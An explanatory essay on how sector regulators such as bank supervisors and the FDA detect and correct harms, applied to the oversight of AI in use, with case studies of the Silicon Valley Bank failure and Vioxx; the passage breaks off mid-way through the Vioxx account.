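# When Sector Regulators Catch Harmful Uses of AI and When They Miss Them

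## What sector regulators do and how harm reaches them

A sector regulator is a public agency with legal powers over one industry or activity, such as banking, medicines or road vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs and many medical devices may go on sale, and US state insurance departments license insurers and take complaints about them. Most of these agencies predate the commercial use of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Their industries now use such software to read scans, score loan applicants, steer cars and turn down insurance claims, so the agencies now oversee uses of artificial intelligence (AI).

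Several governments have since made this arrangement their policy, leaving AI in use to existing agencies and declining to set up a general AI regulator. Whether that is wise depends largely on whether an agency built for banks or medicines can find out that an AI system is hurting people, and whether it acts once it knows. Such an agency deals mostly with deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use on real people or in real traffic. A deployer is often a different company from the developer that built the system, and the agency's powers may not extend to the developer. Cars and medical devices are partial exceptions, since there the agency deals with the manufacturer.

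### The policy in Washington and London

The clearest American statement is the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), released as recommendations to Congress and dated 20 March. The administration advised that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to override (preempt) state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but to spare general state laws such as those against fraud. None of this had become law by 29 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws: an executive order, the March framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection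 agency. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would leave rules for deployers unchanged. One of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive, and the question passes to a Democratic House in January. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a June draft that also focused on developers of the most powerful models and did not directly cover most deployers. Under either text, a hospital or lender that uses AI would answer to much the same agencies as before.

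The British government has relied on existing regulators since a 2023 white paper gave them five principles to apply (UK government, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*). Labour promised in 2024 to add binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing from October, reported that the government had introduced no such legislation and had not yet used its new powers to make AI safety regulations. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. A government spokesperson acknowledged that month that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote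 to a Commons committee that he was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. He has also said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

The government's formal reply to the human rights committee, on 20 November, stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, then told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and there is still no timetable for an AI Bill. The limited movement on legislation concerns developers. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that in October the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems.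 The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop among the gaps in British safeguards for the most capable models.

### Approval, supervision and enforcement

A sector regulator has roughly three tools for controlling what firms do, and the officials who use them learn very different things.

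Approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the firm. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has submitted its test results and the agency has accepted them, so officials get detailed evidence when their bargaining position is strongest. But tests are small and can miss rare harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the firm tries it on 3,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial is seriously harmed is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 per cent. Officials also learn little from a test about how buyers will use the product, and a software maker may change its product after officials have reviewed it. Regulators of medicines and devices therefore also collect safety evidence after a product goes on sale, which is called post-market surveillance.

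Under supervision, officials continually examine a firm and can see its confidential records. Banks are the standard example. Examiners can read risk reports and board papers, question managers, and ask for changes before any customer has lost money. But they rely largely on records the firm itself keeps. Their findings also usually stay secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell a good examiner from a lax one.

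Enforcement after harm includes investigations, fines, recalls and lawsuits. An agency that can demand documents may dig further into a single case than any approval reviewer would, but it first has to learn of the case. It may do so from a victim, a journalist, an unhappy employee or a mandatory incident report, which a firm must by law send to its regulator after a defined harmful event. Much of the AI in use is subject only to this kind of enforcement. At least 13 British regulators have a remit that touches AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, an account of a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Ofcom, which regulates communications, the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles data protection, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence. None of the three can approve or refuse a new AI product in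 advance. Much of their enforcement is reactive, which they attribute more to a lack of money than to a lack of powers.

### Five steps from harm to remedy

Five things have to happen before an agency corrects a harm, whichever tool it uses. In an invented example, a home insurer installs software that wrongly rejects some valid claims for water damage.

1. The harm leaves a record. The customer gets a refusal letter, but the file may not show that software made the decision, still less that the decision was wrong.
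2. The record reaches the regulator, because the customer complains or because the insurer has a duty to report.
3. The regulator has authority over the firm and the conduct. It may have none over the software company that sold the insurer the system.
4. The regulator understands the record. Somebody has to notice that forty complaints about leaking pipes have one cause, and what the cause is.
5. The regulator acts, and the insurer has to pay the claims or change the software.

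The early steps do not always happen. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and people who do not know that software judged them are unlikely to complain about it. The committee also described the systems as opaque, which makes the fourth step harder.

Let *p*₁ be the chance that a harm leaves a record, *p*₂ the chance that a recorded harm reaches the regulator, and so on, with each chance taken on the condition that every earlier step has succeeded. The chance of correction is then the product:

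*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

The steps need not be independent, because the conditions in the formula already account for any link between them. With numbers invented for illustration, the chance of correction is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0675. Doubling the first number, so that every harm leaves a record, raises the result only to 0.135. Perfect legal authority, which would replace the 0.9 with 1, raises it only to 0.075. If all five steps were equally likely to succeed, each would have to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to give an even chance of correction.

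AI systems repeat their errors, which makes the harm easier to detect, up to a point. If the insurer's software turns down thousands of valid claims, some will very probably leave a record and reach the regulator, so the first two factors rise towards 1. That leaves 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.23. More victims may not raise this figure much, since a regulator that lacks authority over one such claim lacks it over all of them. A reform can raise one factor while lowering another. For example, a new reporting duty may bring in so many reports that staff cannot make sense of them. The formula also leaves out remedies that bypass the regulator, such as a private lawsuit or a firm quietly repairing its own system.

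Nominal oversight is oversight that exists in law but rarely finds or corrects violations. In the formula, *p*₃ is high and the product is low. Much of the debate over whether existing law "covers" AI concerns only *p*₃. One speaker giving evidence to the UK Parliament started from the premise that existing legislation assigns liability in the same way whether the technology is AI, linear regression (a simple, very old way to fit a line to data) or another statistical method. That may well be correct, but it doesn't settle the other four factors. The speaker added that the public sector still had to build the capability to apply those laws to AI, which concerns the fourth step.

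Time matters as well as probability. Enforcement lag, the time from the first harm to a binding remedy, is the sum of the delays at the five steps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it takes two months for a record to exist, ten for it to reach the regulator, one to settle who has authority, eight to understand the problem and fifteen to obtain an order. The lag is then three years. If the software harms 1,000 customers a month, it will have harmed 36,000 by the time the order is issued. The insurer may also have replaced the software by then, in which case the order would cover a version no longer in use.

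### Capture and what resembles it

When an agency fails to act on evidence for years, critics tend to suspect regulatory capture. The modern idea goes back to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Firms want the state to use its powers in their favour, for example by keeping out rivals or fixing prices. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to get this help, while the cost is spread over consumers who each lose too little to organise against it. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers had many trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from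 trucks.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), use the term "capture" only when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that suits an industry is therefore not enough to prove capture. Anyone alleging it must say what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute, and show both that the industry set out to change the policy and that the policy changed as a result. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

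British AI policy is a good case for applying the stricter test of regulatory capture. The UK government reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported its plan to rely on existing regulators. A looser test would already count that support as evidence of capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter test it proves very little, partly because the government also counted many academics and civil society groups among the supporters, and partly because a critic would still have to show that the companies had moved ministers away from a better policy.

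Capture is also only one reason an agency might do nothing. An agency may lack the staff to read its files or the legal authority to act on them. Officials may also make an honest error because the evidence available at the time favored the wrong conclusion. These causes look the same from outside, because in each case a complaint leads to no action, but they need different remedies. More money helps an understaffed agency but does little for a captured one.

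Evidence from inside an agency can sometimes separate these explanations. Too few staff should slow down every kind of case, including those the industry does not care about. If the agency lacks authority, there is often a legal opinion that explains the limits, or a request to the legislature for new powers. An agency making honest errors should hold back some safe products as well as let through some harmful ones, whereas a captured agency's errors tend to favor the industry. None of these signs is conclusive. An industry can lobby to keep an agency's budget small or its statute narrow, and capture is then the cause of the shortage of staff or powers. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, described a further difficulty, cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook through common backgrounds and daily contact. Intent is hard to find in such cases,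 even where the effect on policy is plain.

### Blind spots and the cases nobody knows about

A blind spot is a kind of harm that a regulator's normal sources of information consistently fail to show, however many cases occur. Agencies that rely on complaints have a blind spot wherever victims cannot tell that they have been harmed. A customer whom a pricing model overcharges by 5 per cent, for example, usually has nothing to compare the bill with. Agencies that receive incident reports may lack exposure data, meaning counts of use such as miles driven or decisions made, so they cannot tell whether ten reports came from a thousand uses or a million. Another weakness, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out, is that no single body coordinates the many British regulators with some responsibility for AI. A harm spread thinly over several industries could therefore look minor to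 each regulator.

Blind spots also make past cases misleading, because the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 harms occur, with the invented probabilities used above. Of these, 500 leave no record and another 200 leave one that never reaches the regulator. The agency has files on the remaining 300 and corrects about 68 of them. A researcher who relied on the files would conclude that the agency corrects more than a fifth of harms, when the true figure is about 7 per cent. The researcher would also attribute every failure to problems with authority, understanding or will, because the files omit the 700 harms that never reached the agency. Correcting this bias requires evidence from outside the files, of the kind economists have used to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected.

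The sample probably also leans towards sudden, physical harms, since a car crash usually leads to a police report and a wrongly refused claim may leave only a letter to the claimant. It leaves out some of the regulators' successes too. If a bank drops a bad model after a private meeting with its supervisor, or a company withdraws an application that it expects to fail, nobody is harmed and there is often no public record. A collection of well-known cases may therefore make regulators look worse than they are at stopping harm early, and better than they are at finding it later.

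## Bank supervision and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is mostly secret, but it leaves good records. Economists at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, have used its confidential ratings and staff time sheets to study large numbers of banks, including many that never got into trouble. They can thus avoid much of the bias of studying only well-known failures. In 2023 the Fed also published its files on Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed.

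### How bank examination works

An American commercial bank can take a national or a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. A state's banking department supervises the banks it charters, together with either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Banks report their finances every quarter, and examiners visit, usually every 12 or 18 months, to check those figures and review the loans. Since the 1990s, examiners have paid more attention to how well a bank manages its risks, including the models it relies on, and less to what its loans are worth on the day of the visit.

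At the end of an examination, examiners rate the bank from 1 (least concern) to 5, both overall and on each of six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. They call the system CAMELS, after the components' initials. The ratings are confidential, but a bad one can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and block a merger or a new branch.

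Examiners describe problems in written findings, most often as "matters requiring attention" or the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank typically has to propose a plan and a timetable for fixing them, and examiners track its progress. If the bank is slow, the agency can escalate to a memorandum of understanding, which is also informal and normally stays confidential. It can then take public measures with legal force, such as cease-and-desist orders and fines. It can also restrict the bank's growth or dividends, remove its executives and, in extreme cases, end its deposit insurance.

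Bank regulators should have little trouble with the first three of the five steps from harm to remedy, because banks keep detailed records, examiners can demand them, and the law gives the agencies wide powers. Banking is therefore a good place to study the last two steps, in which officials must understand what they read and act on it.

### What more or less supervision does to a bank

Examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that the Fed spent two to three times as many hours on banks it rated 3 or worse as on highly rated ones. Simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less would therefore make supervision look harmful. To measure its effect, researchers need supervision to vary for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

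An office move in 1983 provided such a reason. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made mostly home loans. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which were separate from the Fed, supervised the thrifts. The bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Supervision stayed weak until early 1986, when the other regions promised 250 staff for a six-week round of examinations.

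Federally chartered thrifts faced nearly identical rules everywhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare changes inside the region with changes outside it:

effect = (after − before) in the region − (after − before) elsewhere

Risky property investments, as a share of assets, rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more at the unsupervised thrifts in the region than at thrifts elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The average thrift's net worth was then only about 3.5 per cent of its assets, so losing half the value of those extra investments would have wiped out its net worth. The unsupervised thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting devices. Without those devices, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere.

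Kandrac and Schlusche estimate, in a calculation they call naive, that the loss of supervisors led to about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Much of the region depended on oil, whose price was falling, but other evidence suggests that this does not explain the extra risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same region, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such change. The extra risk-taking also stopped growing when the outside examiners arrived. The study's main limitation is its extreme setting, since almost every field supervisor left just after Congress had allowed thrifts into riskier business.

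Hirtle and colleagues studied a milder difference in more ordinary times. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries have not changed since it was founded, and some contain much bigger banks than others. At the end of 2014, the largest banking company in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another. According to time sheets from 2006 to 2014, supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on roughly the five largest banks in each district as those banks' size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

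The economists matched these top-ranked banks with similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks' share of bad loans was about 25 per cent lower, a weakly significant difference, and their earnings varied about 40 per cent less. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Most of the benefit came in downturns. Hirtle and colleagues estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours was associated with 9 to 10 per cent less volatile earnings, which makes a bank about as much safer as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. They could not observe the quality of supervision, and they excluded the very largest banks because other districts had no comparable ones.

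### Same rules, different examiners

More hours may not help much if the examiners are reluctant to criticise. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tested how much the choice of examiner matters, using examinations from 1996 to 2010 and a rule under which state and federal agencies take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. The schedule is fixed in advance, so the timing of federal examinations does not depend on whether a bank is in trouble.

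Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent, while state examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades. Ratings therefore tended to worsen in a federal turn and partly recover in the next state turn. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the component that leaves examiners the most discretion. In federal turns, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits, although their lending grew at the same pace. These were mostly small banks in good standing, since a bank rated 3 or worse leaves the rotation.

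States whose examiners were most lenient relative to the federal ones had higher rates of bank failure. This suggests that leniency did harm, but it is only a correlation between states and is weaker evidence than the rotation. Local unemployment best explained the leniency, which suggests that state officials were reluctant to be hard on banks when the local economy was weak. Shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the hope of a job at a bank as corruption. A state official who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs helps the bank, but this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the industry sought the leniency.

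The most common complaint about financial regulators is still the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they regulate. Critics fear that an official who hopes for a well-paid job will go easy on a possible employer. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, called for a lifetime ban on officials working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Federal law requires some examiners to wait one year before taking such jobs.

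Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested why banks hire former regulators, using about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking site. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for the private sector when and where enforcement is heavy. If banks hire them for their expertise, more should leave, because heavy enforcement should make that expertise more valuable. The economists measured enforcement by counting severe public orders, such as cease-and-desist orders. Where there were more orders, many more people joined the agencies and slightly more left them, which fits the expertise explanation better than the leniency one.

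The expertise explanation is also worrying, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer complicated rules. Lucca and colleagues described their test as somewhat naive and said it could not rule out distortions at a finer level. Favours done by a few senior officials would hardly show up in data on 34,000 careers. The test also cannot detect cultural capture, which does not depend on wanting a job at a bank.

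The same data show that the agencies struggle to keep staff. About 88 per cent of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. The typical stay was six years, and staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. A lifetime ban on working for banks might prevent some favours, but it would probably also make skilled examiners harder to recruit.

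### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and the funds that invest in them. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. At the end of 2022, over 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so those customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

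SVB put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. Take a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays $1.50 a year. If investors can get 4 per cent elsewhere, the bond is worth only the discounted value of its payments:

1.5 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 + 100 × 1.04⁻¹⁰ ≈ $80

Accounting rules let a bank ignore this loss in its reported capital if it intends to hold the bond to maturity. SVB had about $98 billion of bonds in that category in 2021 and reported equity of $15.5 billion at the end of 2022, so a 16 per cent fall in the bonds' value would have equalled all of its equity. The bank could wait for the bonds to mature as long as its depositors did not withdraw their money.

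The Fed raised its policy rate from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December, and SVB's customers began to run short of new investment. On 8 March 2023 the bank's parent announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in capital. The next day customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and on 10 March they tried to withdraw another $100 billion. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The FDIC first estimated the deposit insurance fund's loss at $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

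### What the examiners had seen

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days after the bank closed. Staff who had not directly supervised SVB carried it out, and the Federal Reserve (2023) published the result on 28 April. The reviewers could read internal messages and interview colleagues, but they warned that they had the benefit of hindsight and only about six weeks. Because the review was the Fed's account of its own conduct, the inspector general's report is a useful check on it. The dates below come from the inspector general's report, Barr's testimony to the Senate in March 2023, and the documents listed in the Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*.

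| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Noted in a joint state and federal report that funding was concentrated and potentially volatile at short notice |
| Early 2021 | Moved SVB from the Fed's group for regional banks to its group for large ones |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, including stress tests and emergency funding plans |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
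| August 2022 | Lowered the overall rating for the first time and began work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate risk |
| February 2023 | Briefed the Fed's Board on rising rates, with SVB as an example |
| 10 March 2023 | California closed the bank, with the memorandum still unfinished |

The first downgrade came nine months after the liquidity findings, and the bank failed seven months after that. SVB had still received no enforcement order by then, and the memorandum would have been only an informal step. It had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*. This is the evidence for the usual lesson from SVB, that examiners saw the weaknesses but acted too slowly.

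The lesson is only partly right. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own summary that supervisors had failed to make SVB fix known problems quickly enough, which is a failure at the fifth step. But it also concluded that they "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, which is a failure at the fourth. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, supervisors and the bank's managers seem to have assumed that loyalty would keep depositors at the bank, and examiners did not look closely enough at how rising rates were affecting its bonds. The Fed's own risk and surveillance staff had produced useful warnings that SVB's examiners did not use, and the inspector general recommended reminding examiners to read them.

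The order of events suggests that supervisors' failure to understand SVB's risks may have mattered more than their delay in acting. In November 2021 interest rates were still very low, and SVB could have sold long-term bonds or insured itself against a rise in rates fairly cheaply. Examiners criticised its liquidity planning that month but issued no finding on interest-rate risk for another year. By then most of the 2022 rate increases had happened, and selling the bonds would have turned hidden losses into reported ones. A binding order in the autumn of 2022 might have forced SVB to raise capital before its customers panicked, or it might have set off the run earlier, and the evidence does not show which.

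The handover from the regional supervisory group to the large-bank group made matters worse. The inspector general found that the regional group had not adapted its methods as SVB quadrupled in size in four years, that it had too few examiner hours and too little experience with large, complex banks, and that the Fed had paused examinations early in the pandemic. The large-bank group was then slow to staff a dedicated team for SVB, and the two groups worked poorly together.

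### Why escalation took so long

Barr put much of the blame on the culture of supervision. The Fed's review described a policy shift that had led to "a less assertive supervisory approach", as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required it. Staff had an obvious reason to say this after a failure, but their account fits the evidence from alternating examiners. Ratings in that evidence varied most where examiners had the most discretion, and many of the findings at SVB also depended on judgement about its managers.

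The review also blamed changes to the rules. A 2018 law raised the size at which the strictest federal standards apply automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed its own rules for many banks between those sizes. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, rejected this explanation and blamed inflation and the Fed's own rate increases. Some independent evidence supports the Fed's view. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 91 banking companies from 2015 to early 2020 and found that large banks took more risk, became more profitable and spent less on compliance after the law relieved them of some requirements. The rule changes probably help to explain why SVB could grow so fast under light requirements. They explain the delay after November 2021 less well, because examiners could have escalated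 their existing findings without stricter rules.

The 2018 law is also the most plausible example of capture. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold. His request shows what the industry wanted, but it is not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because many legislators supported the change for their own reasons. Neither the Fed's review nor the inspector general's findings attribute the supervisors' slow escalation to favours for the bank.

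Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, offered a different explanation in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that examination had come to resemble management consulting, with too little attention to the core financial risks that brought SVB down, and that tougher supervision of the same kind, or more rules, would not solve this. The inspector general partly agreed, reporting that large-bank supervisors tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes. In May 2022, while bond losses were mounting, examiners' new findings concerned the board, risk management and internal audit. Those findings were relevant, because weak management was one of the reasons SVB failed, but examiners failed to combine them with the figures on the bank's bonds and deposits.

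Others have stressed the speed of the run, which Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, said was very different from past runs. Few people expected a bank to face requests for about 85 per cent of its deposits in two days, and the speed helps to explain why nobody could arrange a rescue. But supervisors did not need to predict that speed to see that customers could leave, because the March 2019 report had already described the funding as potentially volatile and the size of the uninsured deposits was known.

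### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2023 the Fed signalled stricter rules for medium-sized lenders and changes to its supervision, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported. Since 2025 it has mostly done the opposite. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, told staff in October that the supervision and regulation division in Washington would shrink by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. The Fed also instructed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes, procedures and documentation. The Comptroller and the FDIC proposed similar limits on their own examiners the same month.

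In November 2025 the Fed also changed how it rates large banking companies. A company can now count as "well managed" despite one grade of "deficient-1", the milder of two failing grades, in capital, liquidity or governance. SVB's parent received that grade for governance in August 2022, which led to limits on its expansion. A single deficient-1 grade no longer triggers those limits. Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, warned in November 2025 that cutting staff and weakening ratings would make it harder for examiners to act in time.

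Bowman's instructions largely adopt Newell's diagnosis. If examiners had followed them in 2022, they might have paid more attention to SVB's bonds. They might also have given less weight to the liquidity planning failures that were the first serious warning, since a missing plan causes no loss until a bank needs it. The effect of the staff cuts is harder to predict. The thrift study covered a region that lost nearly all its field supervisors, a far more drastic cut than Bowman's. Hirtle and colleagues counted only hours worked at the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which carry out day-to-day supervision, and left out the Washington staff whom Bowman planned to cut.

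## Drug approval and the withdrawal of Vioxx

Bank examiners can return to the same bank every year, but drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do most of their work once, before a medicine goes on sale. Afterwards, they depend largely on doctors and manufacturers to report its effects on patients. Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, shows how long a serious harm can continue under that arrangement.

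### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new compound in animals and then notifies the FDA that it wants to test the compound in people. Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers and are used mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

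The company sends its results to the FDA in a new drug application, and the agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then examine it, and a committee of outside experts may advise the agency. The FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not. It also settles the wording of the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for and what harm it may do. Medical devices follow separate routes.

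If nobody in a trial suffers a particular rare harm, the trial only sets an upper limit on the risk. With *n* patients, the limit is about 3/*n* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 5,000 patients that is about one in 1,700, and a drug with that risk would harm about 6,000 people in ten million users.

For slow harms, the length of treatment matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose 5,000 patients in a trial take a drug for an average of three months, or 1,250 patient-years in total. If one person in 200 has a heart attack each year anyway, about six patients would have one even if the drug were harmless. A drug that raised the risk by half would add three more, and nine heart attacks instead of six could easily be chance. If the damage took a year to build up, the trial would not detect it.

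### Why reports miss common illnesses

The FDA's oldest source of information about drugs already on sale is the spontaneous report. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm can tell the agency or the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must pass the reports it receives to the agency. FDA staff then look for illnesses that are reported unusually often with one drug.

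Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with a fuller count of reactions. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported. Officials could correct for under-reporting if its rate were steady, but the rate varies with publicity, the age of the drug, and above all whether the doctor suspects the drug.

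The number of reports that reach the FDA is roughly

reports = *N* × *b* × *r* × *q*

where *N* is the number of patient-years of use, *b* is how often the illness strikes without the drug, *r* is the factor by which the drug raises the risk, and *q* is the share of cases that somebody reports. Officials want to know *r*, but they see only the product.

Suppose older people use a hypothetical painkiller for a total of a million patient-years, and 1 per cent of them would have a heart attack each year without it. There would be 10,000 heart attacks if the drug were harmless and 15,000 if it raised the risk by half. Few doctors would blame a painkiller for a heart attack in a 68-year-old smoker, so suppose they report 1 per cent of cases. The FDA would then get 150 reports if the drug were harmful and 100 if it were harmless. But it would also get 150 reports about a harmless drug if doctors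 reported 1.5 per cent of cases, and it has no good way to tell which has happened.

Now suppose the drug also causes 100 cases of acute liver failure, which otherwise affects about one person in a million each year. Even if doctors report only 6 per cent of these cases, the FDA gets six reports of an illness it almost never expects to see, and somebody will probably investigate. The drug causes fifty times as many heart attacks as liver failures, yet the liver failures are far easier to detect. Spontaneous reporting is therefore poor at detecting rises in common illnesses.

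### Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Because of that advantage, the FDA gave it a six-month priority review and approved it in May 1999. Two FDA officials later gave the Senate very different accounts of what followed. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (Kweder, 2004) presents the agency's account, while *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004) presents the account of a critic who worked as a scientist in the agency's drug safety office.

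Kweder and Graham disagreed even about the evidence from before Vioxx was approved. Kweder said the original safety data, from about 5,000 patients on the drug, had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Graham pointed to one Merck study that had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack at a low dose. Both may be right, since a few heart attacks can produce a sevenfold difference in a small study but barely change the combined results.

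The first clear warning came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck had designed to prove the drug's benefit to the stomach. It compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results, published in November 2000, showed about five times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, because untreated patients would have been in pain and dropped out, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation.

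For naproxen to account for the whole difference in heart attacks between the two drugs, it would have had to prevent four in five, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Chance could have exaggerated the gap, since there were only about two dozen heart attacks in the trial, but naproxen would still have had to be unusually protective. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a 2004 analysis, pooled 18 trials in the order their results became available and found that the results available by the end of 2000 already showed about 2.3 times the risk of heart attack on Vioxx.

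The FDA's advisory committee discussed VIGOR in 2001 and recommended collecting more information. That August the agency agreed to help fund a study that Graham was planning with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. In April 2002 the agency approved a new label that described the heart attacks in VIGOR, but also a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had shown no increase after 14 months. The label advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham complained that the heart risk did not appear in the "Warnings" section and that doctors kept prescribing the high dose just as often.

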